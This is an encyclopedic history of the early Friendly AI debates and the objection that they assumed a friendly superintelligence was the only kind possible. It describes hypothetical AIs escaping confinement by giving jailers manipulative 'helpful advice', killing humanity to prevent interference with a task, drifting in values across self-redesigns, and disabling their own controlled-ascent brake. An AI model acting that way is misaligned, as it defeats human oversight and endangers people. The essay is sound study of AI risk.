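# Friendly superintelligence in the early Singularity debates, and the objection that it assumes a friendly one is the only kind possible

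## The Singularity debates around 2000 and their vocabulary

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, coined the term "Friendly AI" for an artificial intelligence that benefits humans and humanity and continues to do so as it improves itself. He was responding to a forecast, circulated on a few internet mailing lists, that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and take over technological progress. The forecasters called this event the Singularity. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a machine was coming anyway, whoever built the first one should make it benevolent. Critics on the same lists replied that he was taking one benign outcome for granted. They said there might be many superhuman machines, or one that split into rivals, or later machines that dropped the goals of earlier ones. Most of the vocabulary both sides used was in place by 1998.

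### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, set out the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

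Good stated the condition in half a sentence in 1965. He had been more direct in 1959, when he said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in a timeline of early writing on the subject. Friendly AI is largely an attempt to work out how to give machines that aim.

The word "Singularity" came to the mailing lists from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", interfaces that closely link people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The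 new minds would then set the pace of progress and build still smarter ones, and humans could no longer forecast what would follow. He called this point the Singularity because there "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge admired Good's argument but did not believe the machine would be docile. He wrote that it would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not think anyone could confine it. He asked readers to imagine themselves under house arrest, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

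### Superintelligence, seed AI and takeoff

"Greater than human" could mean slightly or vastly greater. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the lasting definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Bostrom posted a nearly identical version to the Extropians mailing list in August 1998. The definition leaves the hardware open, so a group of networked computers could count as one superintelligence. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which Bostrom argued are not intellects and do badly at things any individual can do, such as holding a conversation in real time.

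Some people on the list defined superintelligence differently. Damien Sullivan, a regular contributor, argued a month later that firms and markets already were superintelligences, because they make products, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. The definition matters when asking whether there will be one superintelligence or many, because the count depends on what qualifies as a single mind.

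A seed AI is an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) expected a seed AI to develop in three stages. First, it would work toward general intelligence while modifying itself blindly. Next, it would apply that intelligence to its own design, until it was writing its own machine code. Finally, it would improve its design skills to human level, or acquire more hardware, and continue to the Singularity.

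Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is very fast and a soft one is slow, taking years or decades according to the LessWrong Wiki's later reference page *AI takeoff*. Yudkowsky's definition in the 2001 post does not mention speed. He wrote that a hard takeoff has begun once the AI is improving itself without significant further human input and will not stop until it is well past human intelligence. He did expect it to be quick, and in 1998 he guessed that the Singularity would follow the first AI of "transhuman" ability by between one hour and one year.

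He had illustrated the idea with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that computers as clever as people do the research on faster computers, and that they need two years to double their speed. At double speed, the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's calculation, the number of doublings, and with it computing power, goes to infinity after four years. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, attacked the premise on the Extropians email list in September 1998. He said that over the previous half century many more people had gone into hardware research without a proportionate drop in the time it took to double computer speed, and he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible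 scenario. He still held that once technology improves intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has already been.

Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropian movement, also questioned the assumption of an immediate jump from human-level to superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky replied online in *Singularity Analysis*. Eugen Leitl, a chemist and one of the list's most persistent posters, expected the Singularity to involve a "sea of turmoil" that humans might not survive. Yudkowsky told him in August 1999 that this was untrue, because with a seed AI and a nanotechnology laboratory on the internet, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic. "Or at least that's the idea," he added. The speed of takeoff matters to the later dispute because the first machine may have no rivals if takeoff lasts an afternoon, while a takeoff lasting twenty years leaves time for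 many.

### The lists, the institutions and the people

Most of this debate took place by email. The Extropians were a largely libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, and their mailing list had been running since 1991. Muehlhauser credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. More's Extropy Institute, the movement's organisation, held the Extro conferences, and Extro-5 included panels on the subject in June 2001.

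Hanson organized the nearest thing to a formal debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, among them Good, Bostrom, Leitl, More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist. Thirteen did so. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians list in September 1998. Vinge said there that the form of the post-Singularity world was "not at all specified or restricted". He sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft one, and thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely. Hanson had hoped for a claim precise enough to test, but gave up. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

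Hanson had a point, and the vagueness let people imagine the future as they liked. Another contributor, Mitchell Porter, closed the discussion by joking that he had flipped a coin to settle questions the list still regarded as open. Among other results, he reported that a superintelligence would not uplift human beings and that Bostrom's "singleton thesis" was correct. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world, with no rival able to threaten it.

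In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate, restricted mailing list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". Its rules excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle; anyone who wanted to discuss those could return to the Extropians list. Soon afterwards he started SL4, which became the main forum for the Friendly AI debate. It was named after Shock Level 4, the top of a scale he had devised for attitudes to future technology. He explained in October 2000 that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person, though most people used it for what fascinated them.

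In 2000 Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a non-profit with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI, but within months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent AI might not be benevolent. Three other people in the debate had their own plans for AI. Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, Peter Voss was an entrepreneur working towards general AI, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed superintelligent machines that would learn from human happiness.

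### What "Friendly" meant in 2001

The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI as one that takes actions that are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The definition describes behaviour but leaves open the mechanism and much of what counts as a benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length treatment that followed in June, Yudkowsky (2001) conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers. His own quick summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he offered as a hint for human readers, not as something to type into a machine.

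Most readers in 2001 would have had two pictures of intelligent machines to compare this with, and the institute rejected both. The first came from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which manufacturers build laws into every robot that forbid it to harm people and oblige it to obey them. Vinge had already argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted competitors, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The institute objected instead that such rules presuppose a machine naturally inclined to act against them, and that the story begins when the rules fail. An AI's designers have no such inclination to restrain, it argued, because they decide what the AI's nature will be. It also held that safeguards against the machine's own wishes come too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The 2001 design was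 therefore a plan for a system of goals that the AI would itself want to maintain.

The second picture was the hostile machine of film. The institute classed the AIs of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as "unFriendly", but added that Hollywood had misunderstood hostility as well. Film machines resent their makers. Resentment is a complicated product of millions of years of evolution, and the institute thought it would no more appear unprompted in source code than pepperoni pizzas would grow on palm trees. The same reasoning applies to kindness, so programmers who expect it to arise by itself will fail to do the work of building it in. The 2001 texts therefore did not assume that a superintelligence would automatically be friendly.

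### Relinquish, merge or build it first

Friendly AI was one of several proposed responses to the Singularity. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research and some of the knowledge that goes with them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was far more optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected humans to merge with their machines until, by the end of the twenty-first century, no clear line between the two remained. If that happened, the question of how a superintelligence would treat humanity would matter much less, because humans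 would be among the superintelligences.

Vinge had given reasons to doubt both courses before the book or the essay appeared. He argued that the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He had hoped that enhancing people would be the safer path, but became unsure because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

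The Singularity Institute argued that AI is the only invention that can in theory have a conscience, so a Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than nanotechnology could do to make AI safe. It also argued against waiting, because faster computers make an AI easier to create but no easier to make Friendly, so each year of delay helps careless projects more than careful ones. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* therefore marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign. The argument depends on the premise that careless projects would otherwise succeed, and the institute called its own expectation of true AI within ten years "confessedly unconservative".

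In 1999 Yudkowsky had kept ethics off his list as a distraction from reaching the Singularity. He was still in a hurry in August 2001, but by then he was telling SL4 that Friendly AI should be finished before a hard takeoff starts. Since nobody could be sure when that would be, he argued, a cautious designer should assume it might happen while the program was still developing general intelligence.

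## The objection and the four assumptions it can mean

### Two panels at Extro-5

About 150 people attended Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's fifth conference, in San Jose, California, from 15 to 17 June 2001. The Singularity Institute helped sponsor the conference, and Yudkowsky formally launched *Creating Friendly AI* on the opening day. The programme on the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists two panels on superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the AI developer Michael Korns and the futurist John Smart sat on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Sandberg, More, Voss and the software developer Marc Stiegler sat on "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence".

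The organisers first planned a different pair of topics. In February, *EXTRO-5* (Russell 2001), a notice to the Extropians list, announced a theme on whether machine intelligence was a threat or an opportunity, with one part on ensuring that superintelligence would be friendly and another on achieving it. By 15 March the second topic had been dropped. In another *EXTRO-5* message, More (2001) asked list members to rank possible speakers and added a line on what each panel should discuss. The panel on friendliness was given a question, "Can we constrain future AIs?", and a topic that presupposed its conclusion, "Why relinquishment cannot work." The other panel was asked only, "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?"

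So "convergent" probably referred to people merging with their machines, not to goal convergence, the claim that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same things. In his notes, More also put Joy's proposal to stop on the agenda only as something to refute. His press release in May described the whole conference as a response to Joy and other opponents of powerful new technologies. More listed ten candidates for the friendliness panel, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Of the ten, only Yudkowsky and Sandberg took part.

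Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, written within days of the conference, gives that panel one short paragraph. Sandberg defined friendliness as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human harming actions", and the panel discussed software features that might bring it about. His definition matches the one in *Creating Friendly AI* almost word for word. Yudkowsky had released a first version for comment two months earlier, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), so the panel seems to have started from his terms. The magazine's reporter expected superhuman AI within four decades and hoped the institute had "got it right".

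The livelier disagreement in the Reason report was over whether takeoff would be hard or soft. In a soft takeoff, superhuman intelligence emerges from the many systems people develop to enhance themselves, and it becomes part of those systems. Anyone who expected this had reason to think the question of how to make a superintelligence friendly was badly posed, because there might be no single superintelligence.

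### One objection, four assumptions

The objection is that talk of friendly superintelligence treats a friendly one as the only kind possible. That wording condenses complaints that critics made separately, and they were not all complaining about the same thing. A person who raises the objection may be denying any of four assumptions:

- Necessity: any superintelligence that people build would be friendly.
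- Number: there will be only one superintelligence.
- Permanence: a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, and so will its successors, meaning any later minds that it becomes, copies, splits into or builds.
- Agreement: one outcome would be good for everyone.

The necessity assumption is limited to the minds people build and leaves open what those minds later become. If it meant that every superintelligence is friendly at every moment, it would imply the permanence assumption too. With the narrower wording, any one of the four assumptions can be false while the other three are true.

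Minsky gave a case in which only the necessity assumption fails. In October 2000, Yudkowsky recounted Minsky's worry that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering with its work. The case requires only one such machine, and everyone would agree that the result was terrible. It doesn't challenge permanence either, because the machine was never friendly.

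*Creating Friendly AI* contains an example that illustrates the assumption about number, though Yudkowsky used it to make a different point. He describes a planet whose people argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters believe that driving on the right causes fewer accidents and the Sinisters believe the same of the left, but both want fewer accidents. If two friendly AIs controlled opposite ends of one road, one persuaded by the Dexters' evidence and the other by the Sinisters', cars would collide in the middle because there are two controllers, even though neither AI has changed and everyone agrees on what would be good. Superintelligences could presumably compare evidence and settle the matter before anyone was hurt, so having many reliably friendly minds is a mild problem. It becomes a serious one if necessity is also false, because then one of the many may be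 hostile.

Only the assumption of permanence fails if a single benevolent superintelligence redesigns itself thousands of times and a small error in one redesign changes its values. Each later version then preserves the error. Inspectors would have found nothing wrong with the original version.

People can disagree about whether an outcome is good even when the machine works perfectly. Suppose one superintelligence sincerely and permanently serves humanity, and offers everyone the choice of living forever. Some people may want *nobody* to live forever, because they think a world without death would be worse. They can have their wish only if the machine denies everyone else that choice. Whatever it does, somebody will reasonably say that the outcome was not good for them.

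### What the 2001 texts assumed

Critics who thought the Singularity Institute assumed that a superintelligence must be friendly were mistaken, since it warned about "unFriendly" AI. Yudkowsky even thought there had been a tiny chance that Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, would become superintelligent when Lenat first switched it on. If it had, he thought, nothing would have made it "friendly, much less Friendly". He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the danger. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least taken seriously the remote chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and some of them eventually wrote a paper to show that it could not.

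Some people on the lists did hold the assumption. In May 2001 Samantha Atkins, a contributor to the Extropians list, wrote that valuing other minds grows out of intelligence. John Marlow replied that "serial psychos" are said to be unusually intelligent, and that people tend to value animals less the further they fall below humans in intelligence. The objection is fair against Atkins. Yudkowsky's name eventually became attached to something close to the opposite view. Sandberg, in *What if we succeed*, a later set of slides, gives the label "Omohundro-Yudkowsky hypothesis" to the claim that generic motivations are unfriendly. (Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who argued that very different goals lead machines to similar dangerous behaviour.)

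Yudkowsky did expect a single superintelligence. In his default scenario, which he considered the most likely, one seed AI improves itself and reaches advanced nanotechnology as fast as physics allows. It would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". This scenario underlies his Sysop scenario, in which one Friendly superintelligence runs the physical world like an operating system.

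Yudkowsky did not want the design to depend on that forecast, however. He wrote that a conservative forecaster for a toll bridge assumes half as many drivers will pay as expected, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted Friendly AI to follow the engineer, and drew up tables that set easy assumptions beside the harder ones a designer should plan for. The tables list a lone AI as an easy assumption. The hard alternative is a population of AIs with diverse goals, perhaps evolving, in which one unFriendly AI, "possibly among millions", can severely damage humanity.

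So he had described the critics' scenario himself, in the book they were criticising, but he had not solved it. A method for keeping one mind friendly has no effect on a mind that somebody else builds without it, and the best he could offer was to persuade other projects to adopt the method. He thought that if researchers one day had enough computing power to simply evolve an AI, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

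Permanence was part of the definition of Friendly AI and its engineering goal. Yudkowsky asked for friendliness that would survive drastic changes in intelligence, worldview, architecture and philosophy, as well as programming errors and bits flipped by radiation. He reasoned that friendliness too fragile to survive such damage was probably too fragile to survive a redesign. He admitted that if the system that takes off is stupid enough to begin with, he was not sure any programming or training could create structures that would last. He therefore did not take permanence for granted, though critics could fairly say he had not shown it to be achievable.

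Yudkowsky came closest to taking agreement for granted, though he specified how much of it he needed. He supposed that at least 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem is unFriendly, which gives programmers a definite target. He also required that whatever one person could gain or lose from the remaining disagreement be "vastly dwarfed by the baseline gain shared by all humans". His working model left most moral questions to the individual. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil people's requests. In June 2002 he still described this as the best model of morality he had been able to come up with.

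The 95% figure was a reasonable guess, but it concerns agreement about a catastrophe, and people who agree on that can still disagree about what would be good. For example, those who want nobody to live forever would presumably also vote against extermination. Letting each person choose settles many disputes, but not those over what other people should be allowed to choose.

### The complaint that advocates planned only for success

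A critic could accept all this and still think the advocates prepared badly. The complaint would be that they knew a superintelligence might be hostile, but put all their effort into describing and building a friendly one and had no plan for what to do if they failed.

Yudkowsky was not counting on success. In April 2001 Leitl (2001) forwarded to the Extropians list an email from Yudkowsky to Declan McCullagh, a journalist who had just published an article about the institute. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not necessarily acting because he forecast "a large probability of success", but because these actions gave the greatest probability available. He saw "a good chance" that the government would interfere and spoil the Singularity. He also wrote that "any damn fool" can design a system that works if nothing goes wrong, and that this was why his treatise was so long.

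One of the safeguards Yudkowsky described, which he called controlled ascent, was meant to stop an AI from improving itself faster than its programmers could supervise. In the simplest version, the AI counts the improvements it has made since anyone last checked. At 50,000, it treats further improvement as slightly undesirable, stops anything it was doing only to improve itself, and calls the programmers. If the count passes 51,000, it treats further improvement as highly undesirable and suspends itself until they arrive.

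The brake has two weaknesses. First, it works through the AI's own goals, so a fault that corrupts the goals may disable the brake as well. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to understand fully why it should slow down would probably be friendly enough to take off at any speed. The second weakness is competition. Yudkowsky wanted a controlled ascent to be quick so that a less scrupulous project would not overtake it, and the smaller the lead, the quicker it had to be. A team with close rivals would therefore have the least time to check its AI.

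These precautions all apply before the machine becomes superintelligent. For the transition itself, his rule was "Get it right the first time", with no irrecoverable errors. The obvious reply to the complaint is that no other rule is available. Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. If that happened, nobody would be left to carry out a plan for dealing with it.

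That reply is sound if failure is sudden and complete, but weaker in a soft takeoff, where an early machine might misbehave while people could still switch it off. Yudkowsky mentions that possibility in his tables, but as something a forecaster counts on and a careful designer should not. The reply also addresses only plans for the aftermath. People who fear that an attempt will fail can plan to delay it, limit who makes it, or make themselves harder to kill in the meantime.

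### Leitl's case for delay

Eugen Leitl argued for all three. In September 2000 another member of the Extropians list, J. R. Molloy, asked him how he would ensure that AIs remained friendly. Leitl answered that he knew of no method. He thought the only thing that might work was not to build AIs by evolutionary algorithms until there were mature uploads, human minds copied from brains and running on computers. He wanted to slow the transition, bring as many people as possible up to a level at which they could hold their own, and then let it proceed. He thought permanent relinquishment could not last. He wanted to speed up some technologies while holding back others, and claimed only that this *might* work.

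By the following April he had lost patience. He asked Yudkowsky's side whether they habitually let their children play Russian roulette, and told them to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied that nobody can eliminate every risk of extinction and that people who cannot bear such risks choose badly. He illustrated this with a choice between two policies. One has a 1% chance of removing the risk entirely and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk. The other carries a 20% risk for certain. The overall chance of disaster under the first policy is

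0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

which is nearly three times as high. He said that Joy's relinquishment was the first policy, because a failed ban would leave AI or nanotechnology to rogue groups working in secret.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumed figures. With the same two risks, a ban would be the better choice if its chance of complete success were above two in three. Leitl also thought that even a temporary delay would lower the risk, because people would use the time to become less vulnerable. If he was right, the 60% is too high, and if the risk after a temporary delay were below 20%, the delay would be worth trying however small its chance of stopping AI altogether. Yudkowsky saw that this was the point in dispute, and he ended by asking Leitl to explain why slowing down reduces risk in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases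 risk.

Leitl never went into as much detail as him, but he explained much more of his position over the next year. When the Australian writer Damien Broderick asked what it would mean to be "ready", Leitl said it meant reducing vulnerability, since humans think slowly compared with computers and all depend on one natural ecosystem on one planet. In March 2002 he explained that he objected to starting a self-improving AI during this "window of high vulnerability", not to AI as such, which he considered inevitable in the long run. He wanted protective measures, such as enhancing people, and what he called offensive ones, aimed at the ways a dangerous AI might arise.

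Leitl gave his fullest statement in June 2002, in answer to Lee Corbin, another list member. Corbin feared that the first team to succeed would be one that had left out the "touchy-feely stuff" to save time, so he thought everyone should encourage AI builders to put something nice into their machines. Leitl wanted to discourage the builders instead. He proposed slowing down experiments with self-improving systems, starting with the most dangerous, and closing off the easier routes. His limit was all-purpose AI of human level, and he thought machines as clever as insects or small mammals were fairly safe. Corbin had said that someone, somewhere, would build the AI anyway. Leitl replied that this assumes the event is certain over the whole period and that nobody can intervene, and he believed neither. He thought building such an AI would take so many resources that a secret project was unlikely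 to succeed and stay secret.

Yudkowsky had already given his reasons for doubting this. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, but Yudkowsky objected that humanity is not united in that way. As a test case, he suggested first getting the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Meanwhile, he argued, computers would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of uncooperative states, then factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". The two men therefore differed on whether dangerous AI requires a large and visible effort. If it does, governments can hope to hold it back. If anyone with an ordinary computer can build it, governments can delay it by a few years at most, and careful builders may lose their lead in the process.

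Leitl's position also had problems. He expected AI to arrive explosively because hardware was improving much faster than the software people write for it, leaving more and more computing power unused. Sandberg pointed out that this assumed a sudden jump in what software could do. Leitl agreed that he had of course made a hidden assumption, but complained that spelling out every one would take a day per post. He also thought that AI was probably easier to create than an upload. If so, waiting for uploads means holding back the easier technology until the harder one arrives, and he never said who would enforce that.

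Yudkowsky argued that even someone with a working uploading machine should prefer to send a Friendly AI ahead of any upload, because the AI could be tested more severely than any human. He imagined "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would have to make the right moral decisions despite having half its mind shut down, false information and deliberately planted bugs. An AI that passed would be a strong candidate to go first. But he was describing an ideal world, and conceded that in the real one people might have to send an AI that was less obviously trustworthy. His comparison of an ideal AI with ordinary people is therefore little help in deciding which to trust in practice.

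Some of the people from the two Extro-5 panels returned to the question a quarter of a century later, in January 2026, when More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI online with Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute. Voss introduced them. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers build systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. He called for a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider the result a success if humanity survived, even if the treaty led to a conventional war.

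The others put more weight on the danger of *not* building AI. Max More argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help. They favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over the near-perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded. Some also hoped that people would enhance their own minds to keep pace, which was half of Leitl's plan. Yudkowsky has since taken up the other half, a treaty to restrict dangerous AI. Such a treaty requires a collective "we", which he said in 2001 did not exist. It can also work only if dangerous AI needs installations large enough to find, as Leitl had supposed.

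## Whether any superintelligence would be good by nature

By 2001 Yudkowsky was warning that a superintelligence might be hostile. Less than three years earlier, he had held a view close to the assumption that any superintelligence people build would be good, and had defended it against Leitl and Bostrom.

### The exchanges of 1998

In late 1998 Yudkowsky told Leitl that he did not believe in a Singularity made up of separate individuals. "Goals converge at sufficiently high intelligence levels," he wrote, "just like pictures of the truth." Leitl asked whether this meant evolution would stop after the Singularity, and whether Yudkowsky could back that up. Yudkowsky decided they were arguing from incompatible premises, and wrote out his own and the ones he took Leitl to hold.

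| Subject | Leitl, according to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | After the Singularity there are many competing entities with conflicting goals, and some may try to destroy or consume others. | Morality is part of objective reality. Goals converge on the objective values, so there is no competition. |
| Evolution | Evolution is nearly always the best way to make something robust and efficient, and any better method would produce things with the same properties. | Evolution is the best method for anything without intelligence. Superintelligences can easily beat it. |
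| Design | Intelligent design is fragile at every level of intelligence, because the failure of one part destroys the whole. | Human design is fragile because people are slow and attend to one thing at a time. Seed AIs and superintelligences do not share the problem. |

Only the premises about goals bear directly on whether a superintelligence would be good. The others belong to a dispute over whether stray processes inside one would multiply and take it over. Yudkowsky was unsure what kind of thing an objective morality would be, and wrote "physical? unalterable?" in brackets beside the word "objective".

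He also gave Leitl a reason for convergence that does not involve morality. Suppose the two best ways of obtaining computing power are to expand in all directions at the speed of light and to dive into a black hole. It would be a strange coincidence if they were about equally good, so every superintelligence would presumably choose the better one. This may be true, but it concerns only how superintelligences would get resources. They could still want those resources for different purposes and fight over them.

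Bostrom raised a more precise objection in December. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but said it might not act on that knowledge, noting that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably tied to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

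Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the machine could work out what was good, he asked, what would happen when its conclusions conflicted with the values its programmers had installed? He said he would want to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds, two neighbouring galaxies, when that happened. He also doubted that anyone could foresee the consequences of an installed value. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He put at 1% the chance that such restrictions would lead to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. He planned instead to program the AI to look for correct answers, and hoped that any mistakes in its first version would cancel out.

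Bostrom had added that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. In 1998, he thought every superintelligence would do what was right, but he accepted that this might not include looking after humans. He therefore did not think every superintelligence would be friendly in the sense of being good for people. His *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky 1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors".

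He was not fully confident, and told Bostrom that he hoped and prayed the machine's values would converge on the correct ones, because he had no idea where they would end up if they did not.

### From moral truth to one good outcome

Put in order, the argument for goal convergence runs as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them.
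3. Discovering them moves a mind to act on them.
4. All superintelligences will therefore have the same goals.
5. There will therefore be one outcome, and it will be good.

If this argument were sound, it would support all four of the assumptions that critics later attacked. Every superintelligence would be good, and their number would hardly matter because they would all act alike. Their successors would rediscover the same truths, and anyone who disliked the result would be wrong about morality. Yudkowsky drew the last conclusion himself. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of his 2008 essays on his early errors, he recalled believing that no two people on Earth could have a justifiable conflict of interest over the Singularity.

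Many philosophers accept moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. But the argument that any superintelligence would be good by nature depends on there being a great many such truths. "Needless cruelty is wrong" could be objectively true and still leave open nearly everything a superintelligence might do with a planet.

The claim that intelligence discovers these truths rests on the comparison with "pictures of the truth". We can expect very different minds to arrive at the same physics, because an engineer with false beliefs about steel builds bridges that fall down. False beliefs about morality don't seem to cause comparable failures. A machine that wrongly considers paperclips the highest good can make just as many of them as if it were right. A moral realist can fairly answer that people's general ability to reason also led them to truths about prime numbers that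 were of no use to their ancestors. But this answer assumes that the reasoning that leads to mathematics also leads to ethics. Yudkowsky eventually found the same gap in his own thinking. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he wrote that he had assumed a generic superintelligence was bound to come up with the right answer about morality. He had avoided thinking about where it would get a procedure for finding that answer if its programmers could supply neither the procedure nor a way to find it.

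Bostrom objected to the claim that moral knowledge moves its possessor to act. Philosophers call this kind of claim moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has, for that very reason, some motive to do it. The argument that any superintelligence would be good needs a stronger claim, that this motive outweighs every other motive in every mind. Many people feel a real pull towards giving more to charity and then buy something else.

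Even minds that always do what is right may have different goals. If all parents ought to put their own children first, two morally perfect parents will each try to get their own child the last place in a lifeboat. Doing what is right guarantees shared goals only if everyone ought to aim at the same things, as in utilitarianism, where everyone ought to maximise total happiness.

That example also shows how the final outcome might be good and still terrible for humans. If total happiness is what matters, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with happier beings that take up less room. Yudkowsky's reply to Bostrom suggests he would have accepted this in 1998.

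### A chess engine that plays to lose

A chess engine is a small test of the idea that skill brings the right goals with it. The engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches, with higher scores for positions that are better for its own side. It then picks the move that guarantees the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, a position worth +3 becomes worth −3, and checkmating the opponent becomes the worst possible result.

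The engine still looks just as far ahead and compares just as many positions, but now it searches for moves that will get it checkmated, on the assumption that its opponent will try to avoid checkmating it. Some of its shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves might need adjusting. Chess problem composers call this difficult task a selfmate. The reversed engine keeps all its chess knowledge, which it needs to recognise strong moves and avoid them, so any improvement in how it evaluates positions makes it better at losing.

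A believer in convergence can object that a superintelligence, unlike a chess engine, could ask itself whether its goals are worthwhile. The chess example does not refute this, but it does show that great skill can serve opposite goals equally well, so the believer still has to explain why reflection would be different. A mind that examines its goals must judge them by some standard, and if its only standard comes from those same goals, it will usually approve of them.

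### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky traced his belief that any superintelligence would be moral to a conversation he had after first coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in 1996. Somebody asked how he knew it would be moral, since being a good person is a matter of wisdom, not intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalled thinking this was mere denial. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". Both observations support the view that ethics requires intelligence, but they don't show that intelligence is enough.

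By 1997 he wanted to prove that building a superintelligence was right, and he set out the proof again in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It can be put in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, and let *V* be the expected gain from building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and nothing is gained or lost. Then:

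expected gain = *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*

If *V* is positive, the result is positive, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky took *V* to be positive because humans had failed to discover the meaning of life and a superintelligence could do it for them. If someone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, he replied that either wiping out humanity was right or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

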